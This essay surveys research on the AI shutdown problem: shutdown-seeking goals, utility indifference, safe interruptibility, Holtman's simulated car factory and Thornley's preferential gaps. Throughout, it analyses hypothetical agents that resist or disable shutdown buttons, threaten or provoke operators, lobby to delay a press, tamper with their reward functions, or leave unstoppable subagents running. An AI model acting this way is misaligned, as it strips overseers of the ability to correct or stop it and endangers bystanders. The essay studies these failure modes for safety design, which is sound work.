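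The same essay gives a useful condition for safety. It should be harder for the AI to kill people than to kill itself, and harder for it to kill itself than to do its task. If the task takes 10 hours of effort, breaking through to the shutdown button takes 50, and building a bomb takes 200, the AI does the task. But a more capable AI might find all three easier, and their order might change. A very hard task can also change the order. In the cartoon behind the name "Meeseeks", the creatures find their task too difficult and decide it would be easier to kill the man who set it.

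Operators face a trade-off here, because every obstacle they put between the AI and its button makes destructive methods look better by comparison.

Conitzer's suggested goal, to press the button and thereby shut down, would rule out the bomb, because an explosion that destroys the AI doesn't press the button. But this goal wouldn't stop the AI from hurting someone who stood between it and the button. To avoid that harm, the AI would also need some reason to limit its side effects.

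### What counts as "itself"

"Shut yourself down" is an ambiguous instruction for a language model because, unlike a person, it may not have a single self. A company may run thousands of instances of the model at once, and other people may have compressed or retrained copies of it.

The writer Gwern pressed this point in the discussion of Goldstein and Robinson's draft. One of his examples was AutoGPT, a program that calls a language model repeatedly to work through a long task. He asked what it would mean for a swarm of these calls to shut "itself" off, since each call ends once the model has predicted the next piece of text. If the model runs on another company's servers, it isn't obvious what the AI could or should switch off. Retrained and compressed versions of a model compute slightly different functions, so in a strict mathematical sense they are different models. Gwern doubted there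 was a factual answer to which versions were the same AI.

The answer matters because an AI could satisfy different definitions in very different ways.

| What the AI counts as itself | How it could achieve shutdown | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One call to the model | Finish the call | The larger system carries on |
| The program on one machine | End that program | Copies elsewhere keep running |
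| These exact weights | Change a few of them | The altered model may no longer want to stop |
| Every copy and similar version | Destroy them all | It attacks other people's computers, or the people who could make more |

Goldstein and Robinson recognise some of these dangers, noting that an AI might think it dies when it splits in two, or even whenever it changes. They call it particularly dangerous for an AI to believe it is identical with all its copies and similar versions, since it might try to destroy the whole world to make sure they were all shut down.

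If an AI that wanted to be shut down counted any new version as itself, it would see the new version as a restart and have a reason to disable anyone able to build one. This would undermine developers' plan to learn from each failure and try again.

One of the paper's authors replied to Gwern that a human-level AI would probably have some idea of what counted as itself, and that designers could define shutdown in those terms. For "generative agents", which keep a written record of their experiences, shutdown could mean that the agent stops adding to the record. Gwern answered that such an agent could make the record read-only and keep the same notes in temporary memory, so that it would count as shut down while continuing to operate as before.

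Gwern's objection defeats the definition based on the record, but not the idea of relying on the AI's own concept of itself. Designers would still have to make sure that concept was safe. Or they could specify what has to stop, such as every process on certain machines. The AI would then have no reason to hunt for copies of itself elsewhere, but also no reason to avoid leaving some running.

Slime Mold Time Mold is not very worried about copies, because copies of an AI that wants to die would want to die too. That is reasonable for exact copies, but if an AI makes 1,000 copies and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing the goal, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will lose it. The rest shut themselves down when they can, leaving only copies that don't want to stop. Gwern similarly argued that evolution would favour any version that had lost the desire to shut down. He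 also expected people to work hard to disable such an annoying safety feature.

### Provoking people into pressing the button

An AI that can't reach its shutdown button can try to make someone else press it. A commenter on the draft compared this to "suicide by cop", in which a person behaves threateningly so that the police will shoot. The commenter thought that an AI given a hard task, such as automating AI safety research, would find it far easier to fail so badly that people shut it down than to succeed.

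An AI with an ordinary goal could make threats too, but it would risk more by doing so. The commenter imagined one AI that threatens to blow up a building unless people give it $100 for a staples factory, and another that threatens to do the same unless people shut it down. People threatened by the staples AI will try to switch it off, which would stop it from making staples.

Suppose the staples AI values the money at 1, being ignored at 0 and being shut down at −10. If people pay in three cases out of ten and shut it down in two, its threat has an average value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.7, so it is better off not making the threat. If an AI wants to be shut down, people's best defence against its threat is to switch it off, which gives it what it is asking for. The worst they are likely to do is ignore it.

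People would also have more reason to give in to an AI that wants to be shut down than to one that wants staples. Shutting down the first AI should end the threat directly, as long as it hasn't set anything else in motion, whereas people would have to trust the staples AI to keep its word after they met its demand. The commenter also saw no compelling reason for the shutdown-seeking AI to stop at threats. People are more likely to shut it down if it does some of the damage and could do more. It may therefore prefer a large harm to a small one, while sparing enough operators to shut it down.

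Goldstein and Robinson took this objection more seriously in the published paper than in their draft. The draft said that an AI which manipulated people into shutting it down would do no significant harm, because the only result would be its shutdown. This overlooked what the AI might do to persuade them. In the published version, they accept that the AI might behave in "the most annoying or dangerous ways possible". They think the people who design its environment must prevent this by making good work a better route to shutdown than bad behaviour. To defeat the proposal, they argue, a critic would have to show that no such design is possible, though they accept that there may be none for a superintelligence.

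They suggest a "slow shutdown". In their example, an AI that is supposed to make cute pictures of animals makes disturbing ones so that people will turn it off. The operators cut its computing power until it is almost shut down and can't speed up the process. If good work would lead to a full shutdown in 10 hours, while bad behaviour would lead to 100 hours of near-shutdown first, the AI should do the work.

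If an AI misbehaves to get itself shut down, and its operators control all its computing power, a good response is to slow it almost to a stop for, say, 100 hours before shutting it down completely. This stops the bad behaviour without immediately rewarding it, but it only works as a deterrent if the AI wants to avoid the delay. An AI that wants to minimise the number of steps it runs may hardly mind 100 hours of near-shutdown. The AI could also rig a bomb to go off unless it was completely shut down, in which case a slow shutdown would be the wrong response.

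The forum draft also suggested two shutdown buttons, one for a "happy shutdown" that the AI would want and one for a "sad shutdown" that it would try to avoid. Operators could then threaten to press the sad button if the AI misbehaved.

An AI has a reason to resist a button it dislikes. Suppose it values running forever at 0, a sad shutdown at 0.2 and a happy shutdown at 1. If it thinks it has less than a 20 per cent chance of earning a happy shutdown through work, it should provoke people into pressing the sad button. If it thinks its chances are better, it should work, but it should also stop people from pressing the sad button if that takes little effort. Lowering the value of a sad shutdown gives the AI less reason to provoke people but more reason to resist. In an emergency, the operators might find that the AI had disabled the button they needed. Soares and colleagues found the same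 trade-off with a single button, and adding a second button doesn't remove it.

Another commenter on the draft thought people should commit to shutting the AI down as soon as it made a plausible threat. They would lose its work, but over time the policy would push developers towards better-aligned systems. Of these replies, this one probably protects third parties the most, since the AI wouldn't need to hurt anyone to prove it was serious. But an AI that knows about the policy can make a threat on its first day and never do any work. Developers who need the work then have a reason to abandon the policy, and the people living near the AI's target may have no say in that decision.

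Zhang answered that an AI could bully its operators only if it understood its own situation, which is one of the things his tripwires are meant to detect. This helps if the tripwire goes off before the AI thinks of bullying anyone. Another comment in that discussion called such bullying a relatively benign failure, but added that developers might keep trying until the AI failed in some other way.

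### Subagents left running

An AI can't entrench itself after it shuts down, but before shutting down it can build another AI to keep it off. Arbital's page gives the extreme case of a subagent that takes over all the matter in the universe to prevent anyone from reactivating the original. Commenters on Zhang's post imagined an "executioner" that the AI builds to end it, and a successor that kills all humans before shutting itself down.

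An AI might also build subagents to help with its work. In Goldstein and Robinson's example, operators promise to shut an AI down once it has made enough paperclips. The AI builds other AIs to handle parts of production, and these may not want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson don't think this is a serious problem for promising safety strategies. An AI that builds subagents has to worry, as people do, that they might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one in an undesirable way. It would therefore want them to be safe, and might well make them seek shutdown too.

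One commenter gave a counterexample in which an AI has to write a software assistant for alignment research in return for access to its shutdown button. The easiest way for the AI to make the assistant behave may be to restrain it rather than give it goals that make it safe. People check the assistant, find it useful and let the AI shut down. Once the AI has shut down, the assistant is free of its restraints and starts trying to escape human control.

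The counterexample is convincing because an AI whose only goal is its own shutdown needs its subagents to behave only until then. Goldstein and Robinson's reply may hold while the original AI is running, but in this case the danger begins once that AI has shut down.

The obvious remedy is to make the goal cover subagents too. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* assumes that an AI whose button has been pressed should also shut down its tools and "children". Arbital's *Utility indifference* likewise says that an AI should preserve its shutdown behaviour in any subagents or successors it builds. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* suggests that an agent could count as safe if it has shut down without creating any remote subagents, but notes that their creation may be hard to quantify in practice. For example, it is hard to say whether a scheduled program, or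 a person whom the AI has persuaded to finish its work, counts as a subagent.

"Everything you have created" is still a better boundary than "every AI similar to you". It gives the AI no reason to attack systems it did not create, and the AI should be able to identify most of what it has made. But the AI has to confirm that all its creations have stopped before it stops itself, which gives it a new reason to keep running.

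### Helping other AIs to shut down

Conitzer raises the possibility that an AI would help other AIs shut down even if it cared only about its own shutdown. Whether it would do so depends on how it makes decisions.

Suppose two nearly identical AIs are running in different laboratories. Each has a 50 per cent chance of getting itself shut down without help, and a 90 per cent chance if the other helps. Helping lowers the helper's own chance by one percentage point, and neither AI can see what the other does.

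Under *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what its action would cause. Helping loses the helper a point and doesn't cause the other AI to help in return, so neither AI helps.

Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent asks how well things are likely to go given that it takes a certain action, and it counts what the action reveals as well as what it causes. Because the AIs are so similar, each one's choice is good evidence of what the other will choose. If they make the same choice 95 per cent of the time, an AI that helps has a chance of shutdown of

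0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.87,

while an AI that refuses has a chance of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.52. So each AI helps.

Under *functional decision theory*, an agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure that other agents may also be running, and chooses the output that would be best if all of them produced it. If both AIs use the same procedure, they both help or both refuse. Each has a chance of 0.89 if both help and 0.5 if both refuse, so again they help.

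That help could involve breaking into another laboratory's systems or cutting off a service that people rely on. Conitzer imagines an AI doing this quickly, just before it shuts itself down. On the evidential calculation, an AI that is almost certain to stop and stay off has little to gain from anyone's help. The incentive is stronger for an AI that is still stuck or that expects people to restart it.

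Conitzer acknowledges that an AI harming others in pursuit of its own shutdown may seem fanciful, and he doesn't expect it from today's AI. Fortune (2026) reported a study of seven language models, but it was about AIs protecting their peers from shutdown. Conitzer still worries, because the AI he has in mind would think broadly at a human level or beyond, and people could easily misjudge how sophisticated its reasoning was.

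He says it might be enough to change the goal to "shut yourself down without outside help from other AIs". In the example, a shutdown that relied on the other AI would no longer count, so neither AI would gain from evidence that the other would help. But an AI that regarded its near-duplicate as part of itself might not consider that help to be from outside.

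## Agents indifferent to whether they are shut down

Designers try to make an agent indifferent to shutdown so that it has no motive to guard its off switch or to provoke people into using it. If the agent values stopping and continuing exactly equally, it has nothing to gain by influencing the choice.

Armstrong's 2010 report on indifference begins with a person whose finger is on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI could still misbehave if it first took control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which would be only slightly more difficult for a superintelligence. An AI that didn't care whether the detonator went off would have no reason to take control of any of them.

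### How the correction works

Soares and colleagues showed that a reward for shutdown can be too low or too high, and Thornley has since proved more general results of this kind. In Soares and colleagues' simplest model, designers can avoid both problems by making shutdown worth exactly as much to the agent as the best result it could get by carrying on. The easier it is for the agent to manipulate people, the more closely the two values must match.

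However, a fixed reward soon stops keeping the agent indifferent, because its circumstances change. If the agent wins the lottery, it has a lot to lose from shutdown, and if its plans collapse, it may prefer shutdown to carrying on.

Soares and colleagues therefore analyse a variation on Armstrong's technique that recalculates the reward. It combines a normal utility U_N, a shutdown utility U_S and a correcting term f. If a is the action that the agent takes before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, its utility is

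- U_N if nobody presses the button, and
- U_S + f(a) if somebody does,

where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

Here E is the expected value, given the action and whether the button is pressed. The first term compensates the agent for the value it expected to get if nobody pressed the button. The second subtracts the value it expects to get from the shutdown itself.

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 2 if it is shut down, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone presses the shutdown button. The agent can block the button, but doing so lowers its utility by 0.5.

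- Without a correction, leaving the button alone is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and blocking it is worth 9.5. The agent blocks it.
- With a correction of 8, leaving the button alone is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 10, and blocking it is still worth 9.5. The agent leaves it alone.

The agent also has no reason to provoke its operators into pressing the button. If frightening them lowers the value of carrying on from 10 to 9.5, the correction shrinks to 7.5, and the agent gets 9.5 whether or not they press it.

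The agent still shuts down when someone presses the button. By then its first action has fixed the correction at 8, so the agent gets that amount whatever it does next. If the shutdown utility is 2 for stopping and 0 for carrying on, the agent gets a total of 10 by stopping and 8 by carrying on.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the same idea to any change from one reward to another. In the paper's example, a robot at a concert venue first gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If it counts both rewards from the start, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. Its expected reward is then 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.5 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

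When the robot moves from the door to the bar, it receives a corrective reward that cancels the reward it expects from serving drinks. It therefore gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands, so it gives them only to people who look old enough, and it still serves drinks properly afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for the first reward before the change and for the second reward after it. Designers don't have to understand a complicated reward in detail to correct it this way, and the indifference should persist even if the agent is much more capable than they are.

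### Why the agent won't maintain its own off switch

The correction removes every reason the agent has to influence the button, including good ones. Suppose the button breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's utility from 10 to 9.99. The agent would leave it broken, whereas a corrigible agent would at least report the fault.

The same problem affects subagents. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that has to write the software for heavy machinery before it starts a construction project. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose the small extra effort this takes lowers the project's value from 10 to 9.99. Suppose also that a shutdown would be disastrous if the machines ignored the button, with a utility of −1,000 instead of 2.

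1. If the agent writes the safe software, carrying on is worth 9.99 and stopping is worth 2. The correction is 9.99 − 2 = 7.99, so a press is worth 2 + 7.99 = 9.99.
2. If it doesn't, carrying on is worth 10 and stopping is worth −1,000. The correction is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so a press is worth −1,000 + 1,010 = 10.
3. Skipping the safe software is therefore better by 0.01, whether or not anyone presses the button.

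The result is the same however small the saving and however large the disaster, because the correction compensates the agent in full for any damage it does to its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues think this flaw is hard to fix because the compensation is central to the technique. They also think two of their requirements conflict, since an agent can't act exactly like one that cares only about its normal goal and also work to keep itself and its subagents easy to stop. Telling it to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else would be no better, because it might then use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

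Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent also has no incentive to protect the correction, because it would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting it. To fix this, they suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the second reward. In the first example, subtracting 99 per cent of the shutdown value gives a correction of 10 − 1.98 = 8.02.

This change would also help with the machinery. With unsafe machines, a press would now be worth 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 0. At a 10 per cent chance of a press, the agent would lose 1 on average by skipping the safe software, so it would give up 0.01 to write it. But it would no longer be indifferent to the button, because an agent that cares even slightly about how well its shutdown goes also cares to some degree about whether it happens. If the machines were already unsafe and it couldn't fix them, it would have a reason to prevent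 a press, and if they were safe, it would have a very slight reason to cause one.

### Acting as if nobody will press the button

Soares and colleagues prove that, until their agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it behaves exactly like an agent that has only the normal goal and believes nobody will press the button. This can lead it to press the button itself.

In their example, someone is about to toss a coin. Heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth 0. If it simply watches, its expected utility is 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The only way for the button to stay unpressed is then for the coin to land heads, so

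E[U_N | no press, arm] = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

The correction makes a press worth the same amount, so the agent builds the arm and expects 10 however the coin lands. The arm doesn't affect the coin. It only ensures that every bad result comes with a press, and the correction makes that press worth as much as a good result.

An agent that can't reach its shutdown button could get the same benefit by committing itself to do something destructive whenever its plans go badly, so that people shut it down. The correction was supposed to remove this motive. Conversely, if operators tend to shut the agent down when it receives what it considers very good news, it has a reason to change the operators.

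The agent will also accept very bad bets. Suppose a bet pays 1 if nobody presses the button and loses 1,000 if somebody does, and the chance of a press is 99 per cent. The bet loses about 990 on average, but the agent takes it because the correction to its utility makes up for the loss. If the money belongs to the operator or a customer, they still lose it. Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids the problem with subagents but still leads the agent to take bad gambles.

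Armstrong and O'Rourke treat this "effective disbelief" as a useful tool when the agent can't affect the event in question. In their example, a robot hands out wristbands at a concert venue, and a human checks the age of one customer in a hundred. If the robot's reward counts only when a human checks, it acts as though a human will always check, and hands out wristbands honestly. A shutdown button is harder to handle because the agent usually can affect whether people press it.

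Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news in this way. One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's methods makes the reward depend on what would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy, such as doing nothing. The agent would then switch to its shutdown goal only if people would have pressed the button under that policy. Building an arm doesn't change whether they would have, so the agent gains nothing from it. But if people press the button because the agent does something alarming, the agent carries on, because they wouldn't have pressed it under the default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that this method is no use if people want actual control. Their alternative relies on related events that the agent can't influence, such as the human's random checks, and designers would have to find suitable events for a shutdown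 button.

Poorly designed compensation can still leave an agent with a reason to avoid the shutdown button. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which the compensation equals the reward the agent expects once it has reached the place where people can shut it down. (CIRL is a framework in which an AI learns a person's goals by interacting with them.) Suppose the agent expects a reward of 8 on arriving there, and 9 if it takes another route that avoids the button. The compensation makes it indifferent to shutdown only after it arrives, so it takes the other route. This version also fails to preserve shutdown behaviour in subagents.

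### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

Some agents are indifferent to interruption because of how they learn. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. If an operator keeps stopping the agent on the way to a reward, it may learn to avoid the interruptions, for example by disabling the stop button. A safely interruptible agent doesn't learn to prevent interruptions or seek them.

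They found that one standard algorithm, Q-learning, already has this property, and that another, Sarsa, needs only a small change. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate part of the way towards a new figure:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next situation);
- Sarsa uses r + γ × (the Q of the action that the agent actually takes next),

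where r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount on later rewards.

For example, suppose a robot goes down a corridor. At the far end, moving on is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0, but half the time an operator makes it stand still. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning gives the corridor a value of 10, because moving on is the best action available at the end. Sarsa gives it a value of about 5, because it averages over the actions the robot actually took. If another route is worth 7 and nobody interrupts the robot there, the Sarsa robot learns to take that route, while the Q-learning robot keeps using the corridor.

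Armstrong and O'Rourke show how to fix Sarsa by adding a corrective reward after each interruption. The reward equals the value of the action the robot would have chosen minus the value of the action the operator imposed. Here it is 10 − 0 = 10, which brings Sarsa's estimate for the corridor back up to 10.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the *Corrigibility* paper, welcomed this result in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) as a new approach to corrigibility. But the result doesn't automatically carry over to the agents that worry people most. The Q-learning robot ignores interruptions because of how it updates its estimates from experience. An agent that plans with a model of the world, including the operator and the switch, can predict how an interruption would interfere with its goal before anyone has ever interrupted it. A rule for learning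 from past interruptions doesn't stop such an agent from choosing a plan that disables the switch.

Agents that plan can still be safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong show that designers can make even ideal reinforcement learners, which no computer could run, safely interruptible in deterministic worlds that a program could generate. Designers have to build the property into such an agent, even though Q-learning already has it.

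Leaving interruptions out of what an agent learns can also be bad for bystanders. Suppose a crane earns 10 for carrying a load by the shortest route, which passes over a footpath, and −100 if an operator halts it there and the load falls. Q-learning still values the route at 10, since the best action over the footpath is to keep going. The crane won't learn to take a route where a sudden stop would be safe, however many times operators halt it over the footpath.

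### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) claims that his design meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for a shutdown button. He tested it in a simulated car factory run by an agent that can predict its world perfectly.

The agent can build ten cars in each of 25 time steps. A petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. After six steps, people press a button to stop petrol production, and each new petrol car is then worth −2. The agent can instead build nine petrol cars in a step and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, it lobbies for a later press, and with enough lobbying power it delays the press for as long as the factory runs.

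Holtman first varied how much electric cars were worth after the button was pressed. In a typical run, the agent lobbied to delay the press when they were worth 1.5, lobbied to bring it forward when they were worth 2.5, and didn't lobby when they were worth exactly 2. He then had the agent calculate the correction itself at the moment of the press, by adding what it could have earned from then on with its normal goal and subtracting what an agent with only the shutdown goal could earn. With this correction, it didn't lobby at any of the power levels he reported.

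This correction is calculated from the press onward, whereas the older one by Soares and colleagues is calculated a step earlier and uses what the agent would have expected if nobody pressed the button. An agent that is certain of a press can't calculate that expectation, because it would be conditioning on an event with zero probability. In Holtman's version of the coin example, an agent with the older correction always gambles, even at bad odds, while his own agent gambles only when the odds are even or better. His agent ignores the arm completely, so it may still build one if doing so has no downside.

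Holtman also disputes part of the earlier result about preserving shutdown behaviour. Soares and colleagues model the agent's utility function as outside the world, where nothing can damage it, but Holtman puts it inside the world, where the agent could rewrite it. The agent then has a reason to protect its shutdown goal as long as there is some chance that the shutdown button will be pressed, because a successor with a materially different goal would score worse on the agent's current utility function.

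His main proof needs three conditions:

- The agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function untouched.
- The reward for an event doesn't depend on which reward function the agent is running.
- The rest of the world behaves the same way whichever reward function the agent is running.

The first condition rules out hostile worlds. Holtman imagines a cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if the agent deletes its correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it refuses until the cat offers 5,006 cars. A very high penalty is also dangerous, because the agent may divert resources into protecting itself from giant meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatens to tamper with it.

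If the third condition fails, the agent can inflate the correction. In the example where carrying on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 2, it could build a device that wrecks the factory only if it detects an agent running the pure shutdown goal. No such agent will ever exist, but the correction depends on an estimate of how well one would do. If the device lowers that estimate from 2 to −20, the correction rises from 8 to 30, and a press is worth 2 + 30 = 32, instead of the 10 from carrying on. The agent then lobbies for an early press. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage" and gives an improved correction that prevents it and needs only the first condition.

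The proofs don't fully support the claim that the design meets every requirement. They show that the agent pursues its normal goal before the button is pressed and its shutdown goal afterwards. To stop the agent from pressing or disabling the button itself, Holtman relies on builders to make both actions disadvantageous to the agent. In one simulation, the agent left the button alone when interfering with it lowered a step's production by 1 per cent, but pressed or disabled it when doing so raised production by 1 per cent.

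Holtman's results on subagents are also mixed. The agent can build a second assembly line, run by a subagent that either obeys a stop signal or ignores it. Both versions cost the same, and the corrected agent is indifferent to which it builds. Holtman therefore adds a large penalty whenever the agent couldn't achieve a minimum score under its shutdown goal. The agent then builds the line whose subagent obeys the signal. The penalty also makes it preserve equipment that it will need only after the stop button is pressed. Without the penalty, the agent wouldn't give up a single car to preserve its ability to make electric ones.

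But if the subagent makes only petrol engines and the shutdown goal counts finished cars, the agent loses nothing under that goal when the engine line can't be stopped. Holtman expects advanced agents to keep control of their subagents anyway, because they may want to give them new tasks later. This is plausible while the agent is running, but if a subagent takes orders only from the agent, there might be nobody who can stop it once the agent is off. Holtman also suggests that society could make sure components with built-in stop functions are the cheapest to buy.

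Multiplying the correction by 0.9 also stops the agent from building the unstoppable assembly line, but gives it a weak incentive to lobby, which is the same trade-off as before. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to avoid this trade-off by ranking the agent's objectives instead of balancing them.

Holtman's agent also gives up some performance for safety. It plans as if the button will never be pressed, even when it knows the exact date it will be, so it may improve a petrol line just before people close it. He notes later work showing that an agent can meet all his requirements and still have other reasons to lobby. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes building a stably indifferent agent as an unsolved design problem.

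### What indifference does for bystanders

When the correction works, an indifferent agent won't threaten anyone to stay on. It also won't hurt anyone to get itself switched off, as Goldstein and Robinson's shutdown-seeking agent might. These benefits to third parties are limited to preventing harm before a shutdown, and the technique takes the shutdown goal as given.

Even a perfect shutdown goal would protect people only after someone pressed the button. If the goal gives great weight to lowering every load safely, the agent will lower loads as safely as it can after a press. But the correction cancels that weight before a press, so the agent won't pay for the brakes, backup power or trained staff that would make safe lowering possible. Holtman's extra penalty is meant to fill this gap, but it covers only what the shutdown goal measures, and only up to a minimum score.

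Designers still have to decide what that goal should be. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent that has started constructing a building should take down everything it has started, which might require parts of the agent to keep running for hours or days. An order to dispose of dangerous materials first could go wrong in unforeseen ways. Holtman imagines that the factory's agent has been paying for a hobby club that builds petrol engines. After the shutdown button is pressed, the agent would probably stop the payments, but it is less clear whether it may close the club or must prevent the members from continuing with their own money. He suggests property rights as a starting point, so that the agent stops only what it owns.

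*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a newer method for making an agent with any goal accept changes to that goal. The method aims to make the agent shut down on request, but it also relies on the original goal to ensure that the shutdown does no harm.

Holtman thinks the button should make the agent quickly accept a new goal from its operators, who can then tell it which activities to end and in what order. He prefers this to defining a safe shutdown in advance, because the operators would know what the agent was doing at the time, which its designers couldn't have known. This should work well for winding down a factory or a hobby club. It helps less when the agent is operating a crane with a load in the air, because the agent then needs a safe way to wait while its operators decide.

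## Agents with no preference about how long they run

An indifferent agent values stopping and carrying on equally, so a small change to either can give it a reason to influence its shutdown button. Thornley has proved that useful agents will rarely be indifferent in this way. He proposes replacing indifference with a lack of preference that remains even when one option is greatly improved.

### Three theorems about a shutdown button

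The theorems come from Thornley's 2024 paper. The first concerns an agent that can affect only the chance that someone presses its shutdown button. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if nobody presses the button and 4 if someone does.

- If it leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 50 per cent, and its expected utility is 7.
- If it tries to prevent a press, the chance falls to 10 per cent, and its expected utility is 9.4.
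- If it tries to press the button itself, the chance rises to 90 per cent, and its expected utility is 4.6.

The agent tries to prevent the press. If the 10 and the 4 changed places, it would try to press the button. Thornley proves that the same is true of any agent that prefers one of the two outcomes, even if it doesn't maximise expected utility, as long as it meets six assumptions. In plain words, the six that Thorstad lists are:

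1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. It likes a higher chance of the outcome it prefers.
4. It doesn't care about shifts of probability between outcomes that it finds equally good.
5. It predicts what it will do later and uses those predictions to judge its options now.
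6. It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Designers could try to break the sixth assumption by training the agent to dislike resisting shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) doubts they could do this reliably, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying its user.

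The second theorem shows that agents will often have troublesome preferences about how long they run. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, which means roughly that any lack of preference is an exact tie. If a short run and a long run are both worth 5 to the agent, raising the long run to 5.01 breaks the tie. An agent that can tell good work from slightly better work will seldom face exact ties between runs of different lengths.

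By the third theorem, an agent that will give up something now for a larger gain later will also give up something now to influence whether someone presses the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. Suppose that preventing a press next week would be worth 10 units to the agent. If it values next week's gains at 90 per cent of today's, it will give up as much as 9 units now to prevent the press. At 10 per cent, it will give up at most 1, but it will also be bad at long projects.

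An agent that leaves the button alone must therefore break at least one of the theorems' assumptions. Thornley chose completeness.

### A gap instead of a tie

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it would always choose A over B. It lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose A and sometimes B.

He gives the example of someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. No assignment of numbers to the flavors can represent these preferences, because pistachio's number would have to equal those of both kinds of mint, while the number for mint with chips would have to be higher than the number for plain mint.

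An agent with no preference between two options is indifferent if any improvement to one, however small, would make it prefer that one. If it would still have no preference after some improvement, it has a *preferential gap*. The ice cream eater has a gap between pistachio and mint, because adding chocolate chips to one of them doesn't make the eater prefer it.

A gap escapes the second theorem because it isn't an exact tie. Most human gaps close if the difference becomes large enough, and Thornley would choose pistachio if someone put raisins in the mint. He wants agents whose gaps never close when the options are runs of different lengths. This is the POST condition, and it has two parts:

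1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

A hypothetical badly trained agent cares only about paperclips. It prefers a two-step run with six paperclips to a two-step run with five. But it has no preference between a two-step run with five paperclips and a three-step run with a million.

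POST is meant to keep an agent easy to stop even when its goal is wrong. Thornley describes it as a third line of defence. Developers would first try to build agents that always do what people want, then try to make them reliably averse to resisting shutdown, and rely on POST if both attempts fail. He expects POST to be easier to train because it is simple and doesn't depend on complicated human preferences.

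One worry is that an agent with no preference about how long it runs might acquire one to avoid bad trades. For example, someone who prefers mint choc chip to plain mint, but has no preference between either and pistachio, might swap mint choc chip for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint. They would end up with something they like less than what they started with. Thornley replies that the agent could instead avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but his argument requires only that agents can do it.

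### Why such an agent would allow shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between short and long runs need not resist shutdown at random, because agents in the real world never choose directly between lengths. An agent that resists may still fail, and one that allows shutdown might not be shut down, so both options leave some chance of a short run and some chance of a long one. A competent agent shouldn't treat any length as impossible, because if it did, no later evidence could change its mind.

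The agent is therefore choosing between two sets of odds over the same run lengths. To predict what it will do, Thornley adds an assumption, which he illustrates with a prize wheel at an ice cream shop. You have no preference between the flavours on the wheel, and the seller offers to tilt it towards one of them for a dollar. You would refuse, because you don't prefer that flavour to the others.

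An agent that satisfies POST has no preference about how long it runs, so it won't give up anything to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this property Neutrality. In his main example, an agent that makes paperclips can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown.

| Option | Paperclips if it stops after one step | Paperclips if it stops after two steps | Chance of a second step |
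|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because it expects 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 paperclips if it resists and only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 if it allows shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown gives it more paperclips in both a one-step run (1 rather than 0) and a two-step run (3 rather than 2), so it always allows shutdown.

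The argument works only if resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, since resistance takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal. The same reasoning implies that the agent won't give up such resources to cause its own shutdown.

### Planning ahead without weighing the odds

Neutrality determines an agent's choice only when one option is at least as good at every run length and better at some, so it doesn't determine whether the agent should invest. Suppose an agent is trying to increase its user's bank balance, and can either make $1 now, or make nothing now and $3 at the next step. The first option is better if the agent stops before the next step, and the second is better if it doesn't.

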